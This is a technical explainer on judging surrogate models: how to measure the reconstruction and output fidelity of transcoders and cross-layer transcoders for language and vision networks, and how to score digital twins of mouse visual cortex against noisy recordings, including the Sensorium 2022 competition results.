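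Open transcoders have become easier to obtain, but their error has not caught up to the same extent. *CLT-Forge* reports an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 (an FVU of about 0.2 to 0.3) for CLTs of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The Llama CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. It was trained on 300 million tokens, a tenth of what Ameisen and colleagues used for their largest 18-layer CLT. The paper doesn't give an exact L0 for these results, but the Llama CLT's L0 had fallen below 100 a third of the way through training and was still falling.

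The library can also store activations in a compressed form, which reduces disk use by a factor of up to 3.6 but adds its own reconstruction error of 12.5%. Using these stored activations would mean comparing the CLT with a distorted original, so the test should use freshly computed ones.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) has no single error figure because its transcoders come in many versions. Every layer of five Gemma 3 models has transcoders with target L0s of 10 and 100, in two widths. The two smallest models also have CLTs, with targets of 50 and 150. McDougall and colleagues plot FVU against L0 and find, as expected, that error falls as more features are active.

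These transcoders are hard to compare with Anthropic's CLTs because a per-layer transcoder's L0 counts the features active at a token in one layer, whereas Ameisen and colleagues count those active across the whole CLT. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma has 26 layers, so a full set of transcoders at L0 100 uses about 2,600 features per token.

The other detail is the skip connection, a matrix that carries the MLP's input $x$ straight to the output:

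$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\, x.$$

McDougall and colleagues trained each transcoder and CLT with and without a linear skip connection, and adding it lowered the FVU at a given L0. L0 excludes the skip connection, although it is dense and acts on every token. A fair comparison therefore requires models with equal L0 that either all have a skip connection or all lack one.

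### Whether the error is harmless noise

FVU measures only the size of the error. Errors of equal size can affect the model's output very differently, depending on whether later layers respond to their directions. Wes Gurnee tested this in early 2024 on sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small. He replaced an activation vector $x$ with its reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from $x$, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original output probabilities and those after each replacement. The reconstruction changed the output much more than the random point did, so Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological, since ordinary noise would have had an effect similar to the random point's.

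Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the gap, but objected to the comparison with random directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random change spreads evenly across all of them, so much of it falls along directions where activations vary little and the model may barely respond.

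An earlier attempt at a fairer comparison moved $x$ towards another activation. This partly subtracts $x$, and subtracting $x$ has an unusually large effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved $x$ along the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. The resulting KL divergence was generally close to the one for reconstructions, and nearly the same at layer 6. The match was less consistent in other layers, and they do not explain why.

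So the errors are probably not pathological, at least in GPT-2 small, but they do about as much damage as a random shift in the directions that the model normally uses. Adding random noise of the same size in all directions will underestimate the effect of an 11.5% error.

The damage also grows unevenly with the size of the error. Lee and Heimersheim found that as they increased the size of a perturbation, the output hardly changed at first, and then the KL divergence rose roughly linearly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found this plateau around activations that the model produces, but not around artificial ones assembled from sparse-autoencoder features. Reducing FVU may therefore improve the output greatly or hardly at all. *ReSAE* (2026) even reports a method that explains less variance but preserves a model's predictions better when it replaces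 several layers.

### Predictable and unpredictable error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error one could predict from the activation itself. They used sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations, fitting their regressions on 150,000 and testing them on the rest. Write $e(x) = x - \text{SAE}(x)$ for the error. They looked for the matrix $B$ that makes $Bx$ the best prediction of $e(x)$, and split the error accordingly:

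$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

$B$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. It would have explained none if the error were noise unrelated to the input. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

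A missing feature would produce this pattern. If the model represents a concept as a direction $v$ and the autoencoder has no feature for it, the error contains a multiple of $v$ whenever the concept is present, and a linear function of $x$ can estimate the size of that multiple. Shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to be too short, would also cause predictable error, but the predicted error pointed in a rather different direction from $x$, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

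In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear part's share of the total variance stayed about constant as the autoencoders grew, so all the improvement came from the linear part. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of one autoencoder's error. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part, and its features were slightly less interpretable. A better method of choosing feature activations reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

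They conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part, and that wider dictionaries alone may never remove it. The evidence that some of it would always remain is an extrapolation from a few layers, and in other layers it did shrink somewhat. Both parts affected the output, since restoring either one improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

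These results concern sparse autoencoders, but they bear on the skip connection in Gemma Scope 2. Its matrix appears only in the squared-error term of the loss, so at the end of successful training the derivative of that term with respect to $W_{\text{skip}}$ is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat y)\,x^{\top}\big] = 0.$$

No linear function of $x$ can then predict the remaining error on the training distribution. A skip transcoder removes the linear error without learning the missing features that caused it. This lowers its FVU but moves part of the computation into a dense matrix with no features to interpret.

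A missing concept may not show up in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out what an optimal dictionary can leave unexplained. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors. Labradors appear only when the dog feature is active, so the dictionary can lower its error by tilting the dog feature's decoder vector towards the labrador direction. The dog feature then adds some of the labrador direction to the reconstruction of every dog. The theory also gives conditions under which leftover error is a sign of missing structure. When the researchers applied this check to autoencoders trained on web text, the clearest failures came from features that responded to formatting in web text but to whitespace in computer code.

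A very low error does not guarantee that a surrogate has the right features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a network whose true features are known. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01, but the vectors its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, equivalent to an angle of about 45°. A sparse autoencoder had an error of 0.038 and an average similarity of 0.465.

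Features can also keep changing long after the error has settled. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained dictionaries from different random starting points on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but the features from different runs kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 epochs. If a researcher stops training when the error stops falling, a second run with another random seed may give an equally good FVU but different features.

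## Measuring whether the surrogate gives the same outputs

FVU describes the error at each layer. To learn what those errors do to the model's predictions, a tester has to put the transcoders into the network and run it:

1. Run the original on held-out text and store its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. Replace the MLP output at one layer with the transcoder's reconstruction, let all later layers recompute, and compare the new probabilities with the stored ones.
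3. Repeat this for each layer in turn.
4. Replace the MLPs at all layers at once and compare again.

The single-layer runs show which transcoders degrade the model's outputs most, and the last run tests the full replacement model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) call the fit at a single layer "reconstruction" and the fit of the whole model's predictions "replacement". They found that one surrogate can do better than another on one of these measures and worse on the other.

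### Three scores for the same prediction

Testers usually report KL divergence, top-1 agreement or loss recovered. A language model's loss on a token is $-\ln$ of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered compares the surrogate's average loss with the original's and with that of a damaged model, in which the tester has set the MLP outputs to zero or to their mean:

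$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{surrogate}}}{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 100% means that the surrogate predicts the text as well as the original does, and 0% means that it does no better than the damaged model.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and in the test set the text "She poured a cup of" continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half.

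| Model | tea | coffee | milk | KL from original | Same top token? | Average loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | yes | 0.857 | 100% |
| Surrogate A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.006 | no | 0.857 | 100% |
| Surrogate B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.53 | yes | 2.313 | 32% |
| Damaged model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.55 | no | 2.996 | 0% |

Surrogate B has the right top token and a KL almost as large as the damaged model's. Its KL is

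$$0.45\ln\tfrac{0.45}{0.98} + 0.40\ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.01} + 0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.01} = -0.350 + 1.476 + 0.406 \approx 1.53.$$

Nearly all of this comes from "coffee" and "milk", which are quite likely under the original but have almost no probability under B. Someone who used B to generate text would hardly ever see "coffee". Top-1 agreement doesn't detect this because it depends only on which word ranks first. It also counts A as a failure because the original's top words were nearly tied, even though no probability in A is off by more than 0.05.

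Loss recovered has a different weakness. It compares the surrogate with the text instead of with the original. Surrogate A swaps the original's probabilities for "tea" and "coffee", but its loss is the same as the original's because both words are equally common in the text. The score also depends heavily on the damaged model. If removing the MLPs had left each token with a probability of one third, the damaged model's loss would be 1.099 and surrogate B's score would drop from 32% to about −500%.

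Of the three, only KL is zero exactly when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Its average can still mislead, because a few positions where the surrogate gives a likely token almost no probability can outweigh thousands of good ones. Reporting the median as well helps.

### Why swapping all the layers is harder

If a tester replaces only layer 10 with its transcoder, the transcoder receives the kind of input it was trained on. In the full replacement model, its input also contains the errors of the transcoders below it. Those errors may switch off a feature that was just above its threshold, switch on another, or shift attention to different words. The resulting new errors add to the inherited ones, and the total grows faster when each layer strongly amplifies changes in its input.

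*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* measured this growth by replacing progressively more of the network, starting from the last layers. The original model was CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer image model that classifies a picture by finding the class name whose text embedding is closest to the picture's own embedding. The table gives its accuracy on two sets of labelled images, with the MLPs replaced at every position in each image.

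| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100, CLT | CIFAR-100, per-layer transcoders | ImageNet-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 61.65% | 80.42% | 80.42% |
| Last 2 | 61.20% | 61.48% | 80.58% | 80.74% |
| Last 5 | 62.08% | 61.10% | 80.44% | 80.02% |
| Last 9 | 54.84% | 56.16% | 75.36% | 76.54% |
| All 12 | 51.12% | 53.89% | 68.90% | 70.10% |

Replacing the last five layers lowers performance very little, but replacing all 12 lowers it by 8 to 12 percentage points. The CLT also does slightly worse than per-layer transcoders once the replacement covers most of the network. Ameisen and colleagues found the opposite in their 18-layer language model, where CLTs matched the original's top token more often than per-layer transcoders did with the same total number of features.

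The network computes its prediction from one position, the [CLS] token, which gathers information from the rest of the image. When the researchers replaced the MLP outputs at only that position, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still 61.74% even when they did so in all 12 layers. The original MLPs still processed every other position, and attention brought their results into the [CLS] token at each layer, so errors had less chance to build up.

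Reconstruction error was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. On CIFAR-100, with a version of the model that divides images into smaller patches, two CLTs with different activation functions each explained an average of 93.7% of the variance. When all layers were replaced, one CLT lowered accuracy from 65.97% to 62.45%, and the other lowered it to 58.82%.

The accuracy tests used "the same test splits used for training CLTs", which could mean test images from the same datasets or images that the CLTs had already seen. If the CLTs had already seen them, the drop in accuracy could be larger on new images.

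### What the published figures measured

Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% agreement using a full replacement model, without error terms. They kept only prompts that the original model got right, so the surrogate also predicted the correct token on 50% of them.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report much higher agreement. They studied software that lets a language model keep notes about a user between conversations. The model extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored note, and later answers questions from the notes. They compared four Qwen-3 models with their replacement models, which use per-layer transcoders, on 50 prompts for each of these three stages. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, top-1 agreement was 98.7% (two disagreements in 150 prompts) and the average KL was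 0.0004. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had four disagreements each, but a difference of two prompts is too small to rank the transcoders.

Mao and colleagues don't state whether the replacement model in this test included error terms. It probably did, because they describe building only one replacement model, a local one with error terms. The KL is also about 20 times smaller than the vision study measured after replacing only the last MLP, although the two studies' outputs are too different for an exact comparison.

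With error terms, the agreement should be perfect apart from rounding, which could explain two disagreements. Mao and colleagues ran everything in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can reverse a near tie. In *DifFRACT*, later denoising steps amplified tiny rounding differences. When the local replacement model of FLUX.1 [schnell] was used for only the first of four steps, the final result had an average cosine similarity of 0.985 with the original's. When it was used for only the last step, the similarity was 1.0000.

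Mao and colleagues found no sign of a circuit for extracting facts in the 0.6B model, and they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. The figure supports this argument only if they left out error terms, because agreement doesn't reflect the transcoders' quality when those terms are included.

The prompts were also easier to match than ordinary text. Each follows a template and stops just before the answer, so at the decision stage the next word should be one of only four options. Mao and colleagues also computed KL over only the 100 highest-scoring tokens, which leaves out any differences among the rest.

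*DifFRACT* also includes a test without error terms. The researchers replaced 32 MLPs in 16 of the network's 57 blocks at all four denoising steps, left the other 41 blocks unchanged, and generated images for 512 prompts. They compared the final latents, the numbers that a decoder turns into a picture. The average cosine similarity with the original network's latents was 0.784, and the mean squared error was 0.479. The pictures kept their overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Interpreting the 0.784 requires a baseline, such as the similarity between images that start from the same noise but have different prompts.

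| Original | What the surrogate replaced | Error terms | Test inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer language model (Ameisen and colleagues) | All 17 MLPs | No | Text on which the original was right but under 80% confident | 50% top-1 agreement |
| Qwen-3 0.6B (Mao and colleagues) | All 28 MLPs | Not stated | 150 prompts built from templates | 98.7% top-1 agreement, KL 0.0004 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*) | All 12 MLPs | No | CIFAR-100 images | Accuracy falls from 61.65% to 51.12% |
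| FLUX.1 [schnell] (*DifFRACT*) | 32 MLPs in 16 of 57 blocks | No | 512 image prompts | Cosine similarity 0.784 |

These results can't be used to rank the surrogates because the tests differ. Ameisen and colleagues removed the easiest tokens from their test, while Mao and colleagues' templates leave few plausible answers. A language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens, the vision model predicts one of 100 classes, and FLUX produces an image, so top-1 agreement doesn't apply to it. A fair comparison requires surrogates of the same original, tested on the same inputs with the same measure and without error terms.

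The vision result compares the surrogate with the correct labels, so it doesn't measure agreement with the original model either. Accuracy fell from 61.65% to 51.12%, a drop of 10.5 points, so the two models agree on at most 89.5% of images. They could agree on as few as 12.8%, the smallest possible share that both classify correctly. In the [CLS]-only test, accuracy hardly changed, but that guarantees agreement on only 23.4% of images.

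In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students often classified accurately while disagreeing with their teachers on many inputs, even when both had the same architecture and a perfect copy was therefore possible. The students often failed to match the teacher even on the data used for distillation, and Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was optimisation. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is welcome if the goal is a good classifier, but a surrogate has to reproduce the original's mistakes too.

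### Lower KL despite a higher reconstruction error

A transcoder is worth training only if it does better than alternatives that take less compute. One is to keep the original network's neurons and set all but the most active ones to zero. Ameisen and colleagues reported that this was worse than transcoders at both reconstruction and matching the network's outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this result on Gemma 3 4B, but then showed that with a small amount of training, the neurons matched the outputs better than transcoders did.

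The models they studied have gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units because positive and negative activations usually respond to different things. At each token they keep the $k$ neurons with the largest activations in absolute value, with $k$ from 32 to 128, and set the others to zero. Multiplying the remaining activations by $W_{\text{down}}$ gives the pruned output $y$. On Gemma 3 4B, pruning gave a high KL and an FVU above 1. They suspect the cause is the extra normalisation that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP.

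They then trained a linear correction for each layer,

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b,$$

with $W_{\text{recon}}$ starting as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Because $W_{\text{recon}}$ can be multiplied into $W_{\text{down}}$, the correction amounts to giving every neuron a new output vector. The number of active neurons stays the same.

With this correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL than transcoders, although their FVU was still much higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same in the other models they tested. Adding a skip connection from the MLP's input lowered the neurons' FVU but not their KL. In the comparison across models, the neurons had a higher FVU than the transcoders without the skip connection and a lower one with it. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

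The comparison is biased towards the neurons, though, because the training loss for their correction included the KL between the surrogate's predictions and the original's. The correction could therefore learn to avoid the errors that most affect later layers. The transcoders had no such training before the test. A fairer comparison would give them the same linear correction and the same training. The current result shows that FVU and KL can rank two surrogates in opposite orders, but it doesn't show that neurons are the better units.

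Transcoders were clearly better at representing specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair. The text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features from their strongest activations alone, but harder when the examples included weaker ones. A researcher who wants readable features may therefore still prefer the transcoder, even with a higher KL.

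### Comparing how outputs change

Two functions can give the same output for an input but respond differently when the input changes. At $x = 1$, both $y = x^2$ and $y = 1$ equal 1, but their slopes are 2 and 0. An MLP's equivalent of a slope is its Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much a tiny change in each input number changes each output number.

For a transcoder, the Jacobian is simple. Each active feature $f$ contributes its decoder vector $d_f$ times its encoder vector $e_f$, and inactive features contribute nothing:

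$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

Shabalin and Piotrowski computed this matrix and the original MLP's Jacobian on 64 stretches of web text, each 128 tokens long. They measured the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3.

They then split the transcoder's features into two groups. What they call neuron features have encoder and decoder vectors that both closely match those of one neuron in the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. These features alone reached about 0.3, the same as the full transcoder, while the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. In the late layers, pruned neurons without any learned correction matched or beat the full transcoder. They beat the six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders tested by 0.1 to 0.2 in those layers.

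This is partly true by definition. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a feature that copies a neuron must resemble one of the terms. The result for features that don't copy neurons is more informative. They make up over 90% of the layer-22 transcoder and produce at least 36% of its activations, but they explain almost none of the MLP's response to small changes in its input.

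This test covers only tiny changes to the input of one MLP. Researchers make much larger changes when they use a surrogate to predict the effect of switching a concept off, and testing those predictions requires making the same change in the original. Still, a similarity of 0.3 is a reason to distrust such predictions, even when the transcoder's outputs are accurate on unmodified text.

### Training the surrogate twice

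If a feature reflects something in the original model, a second transcoder trained on the same data should find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active at each token (here 64), on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting values. The researchers counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

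| Features in the transcoder | Shared features | Shared features that are neuron features | Share of all activations from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger increased the number of shared features to only slightly more than double. In the largest transcoder, about 2% of features had a match in the other run, and features without a match produced 86% of the activations. For comparison, the original layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if positive and negative activations count separately. At every size except the largest, most shared features were neuron features.

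Some of the disagreement may come from the training method. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of features that didn't match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values. Many had barely moved, so differences between runs are unsurprising.

Transcoders with JumpReLU gave a different result. At the same size, about 67,000 features recurred in the second run, but only about 13,000 of the transcoder's features were neuron features. Most of the recurring features therefore correspond to no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what they represent. Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs and the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also use JumpReLU, so we can't assume that their reproducible features are mostly copies of neurons.

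When two transcoder runs predict equally well, output scores don't help a researcher choose between their features. A practical check is to train a second transcoder with a different seed and see whether the features in a proposed explanation appear again. This is feasible for a single layer, but for a large CLT it doubles an already large amount of training compute. Recurrence is still weaker evidence than a test on the original network, because both runs share the same training objective and can produce the same error.

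## Scoring a digital twin against noisy recordings

Even a perfect twin can't predict how a neuron's responses to the same image vary, so a correlation of 0.5 between prediction and recording may come from an excellent twin of a noisy neuron or a poor twin of a reliable one. To tell these apart, researchers estimate the noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect twin would get, and divide the actual score by it.

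### The highest attainable correlation

Suppose an experimenter shows each test stimulus $N$ times. The response on showing $n$ has two parts,

$$R_n = s + \varepsilon_n,$$

where $s$ is the average that endless showings would converge on and $\varepsilon_n$ is whatever differs this time. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, call the variance of $s$ across stimuli the signal power ($SP$) and the variance of $\varepsilon_n$ the noise power ($NP$). Averaging the $N$ showings leaves the signal as it was and divides the noise power by $N$, so the averaged response $y$ has a variance of $SP + NP/N$.

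A perfect twin predicts $s$ exactly. Because the noise is unrelated to $s$, the covariance between this prediction and $y$ is just $SP$, and their correlation is

$$CC_{\max} = \frac{SP}{\sqrt{SP\,(SP + NP/N)}} = \sqrt{\frac{SP}{SP + NP/N}}.$$

Dividing a twin's raw correlation by $CC_{\max}$ gives the normalised correlation, CC_norm.

A neuron with a signal power of 0.2 and a noise power of 0.8, shown each image 10 times, has a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.2/0.28} \approx 0.845$. A twin with a raw correlation of 0.55 then has a CC_norm of $0.55/0.845 \approx 0.65$. Squaring this shows that the twin captures about 42% of the explainable variance, the part that depends on the stimulus. Squaring the raw correlation would give only 30%.

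Nobody observes $SP$ directly, but repeats make it possible to estimate, because averaging shrinks the noise and spares the signal:

$$SP = \frac{N\,\text{Var}(y) - TP}{N-1},$$

where $TP$ is the average variance of a single showing. In the example, $(10 \times 0.28 - 1.0)/9 = 0.2$. An older method splits the showings into halves, correlates the two averages and extrapolates to the ceiling. Each split gives a slightly different answer, and there are 92,378 ways to halve 20 showings. Schoppe and colleagues proved that the formula for $SP$ leads to the same ceiling without any splitting.

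The calculation assumes that all variability between showings is noise. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses*, a study of hearing, states this assumption. It also sets CC_norm equal to the raw correlation when a recording has only one showing, which amounts to treating the recording as noise-free. A perfect twin of the example neuron would then score 0.447 instead of 1, so averaging such scores with scores from repeated recordings is a mistake.

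### Few repeats and weak neurons

The estimated ceiling is itself uncertain. With 100 test images and normally distributed noise, the estimate of the example neuron's signal power (0.2) has a standard error of about 0.03 when each image is shown 10 times and about 0.10 when each is shown twice.

Signal power is harder to estimate for neurons that barely respond to the images. If the signal power is 0.02 and the noise power is 0.98, ten showings give a standard error of 0.017, nearly as large as the signal power itself. About one such neuron in eight will get a negative estimate, which leaves CC_norm undefined because it requires the square root of $SP$. Another might get an estimate of 0.005, a quarter of the true value, which doubles its CC_norm, so a twin with a true score of 0.6 would appear to score 1.2. Reporting the median over neurons reduces the effect of these errors. Dropping neurons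 with little signal also helps, but the score then describes only the neurons that remain.

### Errors of scale and offset

Doubling all of a twin's predicted responses and adding 5 spikes per second doesn't change its correlation with the neuron. Schoppe and colleagues think a score should prioritize the pattern of responses over their scale and offset, because multiplying by one constant and adding another can correct scale and offset, while missing the pattern is a more fundamental failure. That is reasonable if the twin is used to find the orientation a neuron prefers, but less so if it is used to compare how strongly two neurons respond, because the twin's scale may be wrong by a different factor for each.

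The fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) does penalise these errors. Willeke, Fahey and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensorium competition on predicting large-scale mouse primary visual cortex activity*, define it for responses $r_{ij}$ to image $i$ on showing $j$ and predictions $o_i$ as

$$\text{FEVE} = 1 - \frac{\overline{(r_{ij} - o_i)^2} - \sigma^2}{\text{Var}[r] - \sigma^2},$$

where the bar denotes the average over all showings and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance estimated from repeats. A perfect model scores 1 and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. If the twin in the example has the scale and offset that minimise its squared error, its FEVE is 0.42, the square of its CC_norm. If it then doubles every deviation from the mean, CC_norm stays at 0.65 and FEVE drops to 0.

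FEVE has no lower limit, so a few badly predicted neurons can substantially lower the average. Schoppe and colleagues saw this with a closely related measure on 77 neurons in ferret auditory cortex. The mean score was 15% but rose to over 19% when they counted negative scores as zero.

### Single showings and behaviour

A tester can also correlate predictions with responses to individual showings. The ceiling for the example neuron is then $\sqrt{0.2/1.0} \approx 0.447$, and the same twin that scored 0.55 on averages scores 0.29. Raw correlations from two papers are therefore comparable only if they were computed on averages over the same number of showings and the neurons are about equally noisy.

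Single-trial scores are most useful when the twin receives the animal's behaviour as an input. Suppose running accounts for 0.2 of the example neuron's noise power of 0.8. That 0.2 is noise for a twin that receives only the image, but a twin that also receives running speed could predict it, which raises the single-trial ceiling to $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. Its score can rise even if it models vision no better. Averaging over showings hides most of this gain, because the effects of running largely average out with the rest of the noise.

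Repeated images aren't enough to estimate the higher ceiling, because the mouse never runs and looks in exactly the same way twice, so the twin's full input never repeats. Willeke and colleagues don't compute FEVE for models that use behaviour, since dividing by the image-only ceiling would inflate their scores, possibly above 1. Wang and colleagues report CC_norm for a twin with behavioural inputs, but the bias is probably small, since removing the module for running and pupil size hardly lowered the twin's accuracy.

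### How Sensorium 2022 scored its entries

Sensorium 2022 was a public competition to predict the responses of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice to greyscale photographs. The organisers recorded from seven mice and released all the data from five of them. For the other two, they released the responses to about 5,000 training images, each shown once, and withheld the responses to 200 test images, each shown 10 times. They used half the test images for a live leaderboard, which accepted one submission a day. They used the other half to choose the winners, and released those scores only after submissions closed.

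The competition had two tracks, each with its own mouse. In one, models received only the image, and the organisers ranked them by how well their predictions correlated with the average response over the 10 showings. In the other, models also received running speed, pupil size and eye position, and the organisers ranked them by single-trial correlation. Neither ranking corrected for noise. *Retrospective on the SENSORIUM 2022 competition* (Willeke, Fahey and colleagues, 2023) reports 172 submissions from 26 teams, and the table gives its results on the final test images.

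| Track | Model | Single-trial correlation | Averaged correlation | FEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | Linear baseline | 0.207 | 0.377 | 0.232 |
| | Deep network baseline | 0.287 | 0.528 | 0.439 |
| | Third place | 0.319 | 0.587 | 0.516 |
| | Second place | 0.325 | 0.598 | 0.503 |
| | First place | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.559 |
| Image and behaviour | Linear baseline | 0.266 | 0.385 | – |
| | Deep network baseline | 0.384 | 0.578 | – |
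| | Third place | 0.410 | 0.618 | – |
| | Second place | 0.437 | 0.650 | – |
| | First place | 0.453 | 0.632 | – |

The choice of score changed the order twice. In the image-only track, the second-placed model had a higher correlation than the third but a lower FEVE. Its training loss included a correlation term with a weight of 1,000, and training mainly for correlation does little to correct the scale of the predictions. FEVE also covers only the 4,319 of 7,776 neurons whose explainable variance exceeded 15%, so the difference in neurons could be part of the reason. In the behaviour track, the runner-up predicted average responses better than the winner, which suggests that the winner led because it better predicted the variation between showings of the same image.

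The neuron counts are also inflated. The microscope scanned planes only 5 micrometres apart, so one cell often appears in several planes and is counted as several neurons. The organisers conservatively estimate that the 54,569 neurons counted in the seven recordings come from a little over 28,000 cells.

Deng, Schwendeman and Guan (2024) describe the image-only winner in *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning*. They gave the network the position of the main objects in each picture and averaged the predictions of several networks, each trained on a different split of the data. On the five public mice, averaging five networks raised the correlation by about 5%, and going from five to ten added less than 1%. Changes to the inputs and architecture added about another 5%. The official baseline was a single network, so a good part of the winner's lead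 came from averaging. That lead fell from 15.8% on the leaderboard images to 13.6% on the final ones, a small drop that one would expect if a team had tuned its model to the leaderboard.

Individual neurons also varied widely around the average of 0.600. In the public mice, 49% of neurons had a correlation above 0.65 and 7% had one below 0.35.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 323 recording sessions from 73 mice. It accepts any combination of video, behaviour and the activity of other neurons. On the two Sensorium 2022 test mice, its single-trial correlation was 0.37 in the image-only track, compared with 0.33 for the 2022 winner. In the behaviour track, it matched the winner's 0.45.

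The improvement to 0.37 may come from running and pupil data rather than from better modelling of vision. OmniMouse received these data in every training configuration that included video. If it also had them in the image-only test, it had an advantage over models that saw only the picture. In the behaviour track, where both models had such data, far more training data brought no gain to two decimal places. The Sensorium 2023 videos allow a cleaner comparison. On these, an ensemble of small OmniMouse models trained on only the competition's ten mice scored 0.332, compared with the winner's 0.291.

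Other recent scores are hard to compare with these. *AVM* (2025) uses the five Sensorium mice whose test responses are public, so its test set differs from the competition's, and anyone can tune a model on that test set. Wang and colleagues report a median CC_norm of 0.58 to 0.76 across their MICrONS recordings, or about 34% to 58% of the explainable variance for the median neuron, but these scores are for video and are corrected for noise.

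### Model error and unassigned variance

The image-only results permit a rough estimate of how much of the gap is model error. When a model sees only the image, the ratio of its averaged to its single-trial correlation depends on the neurons and not on the model. The ratio is indeed almost the same for all five models in the table, between 1.82 and 1.85. If all neurons were alike, this would put the signal at about 21% of the variance of a single showing and the ceiling for averaged responses at about 0.86. The winner's CC_norm would be about 0.70, and the variance of the averaged responses would divide as follows:

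| Part of the averaged response | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Explained by the winning model | 36% |
| Repeatable, but missed by the model | 37% |
| Noise left after 10 showings | 27% |

Real neurons differ widely, so these shares are approximate. The result is similar for the more reliable neurons, whose FEVE of 0.559 means that the model misses 44% of their explainable variance.

The 37% is model error, and some of it can be removed. Any gain Deng and colleagues got from averaging networks must have come from reducing this error, because averaging predictions can't remove noise from the test recordings. More training data would probably reduce it further. OmniMouse improved little beyond 80 million parameters, but its predictions from video kept improving as the training data grew past 100 sessions.

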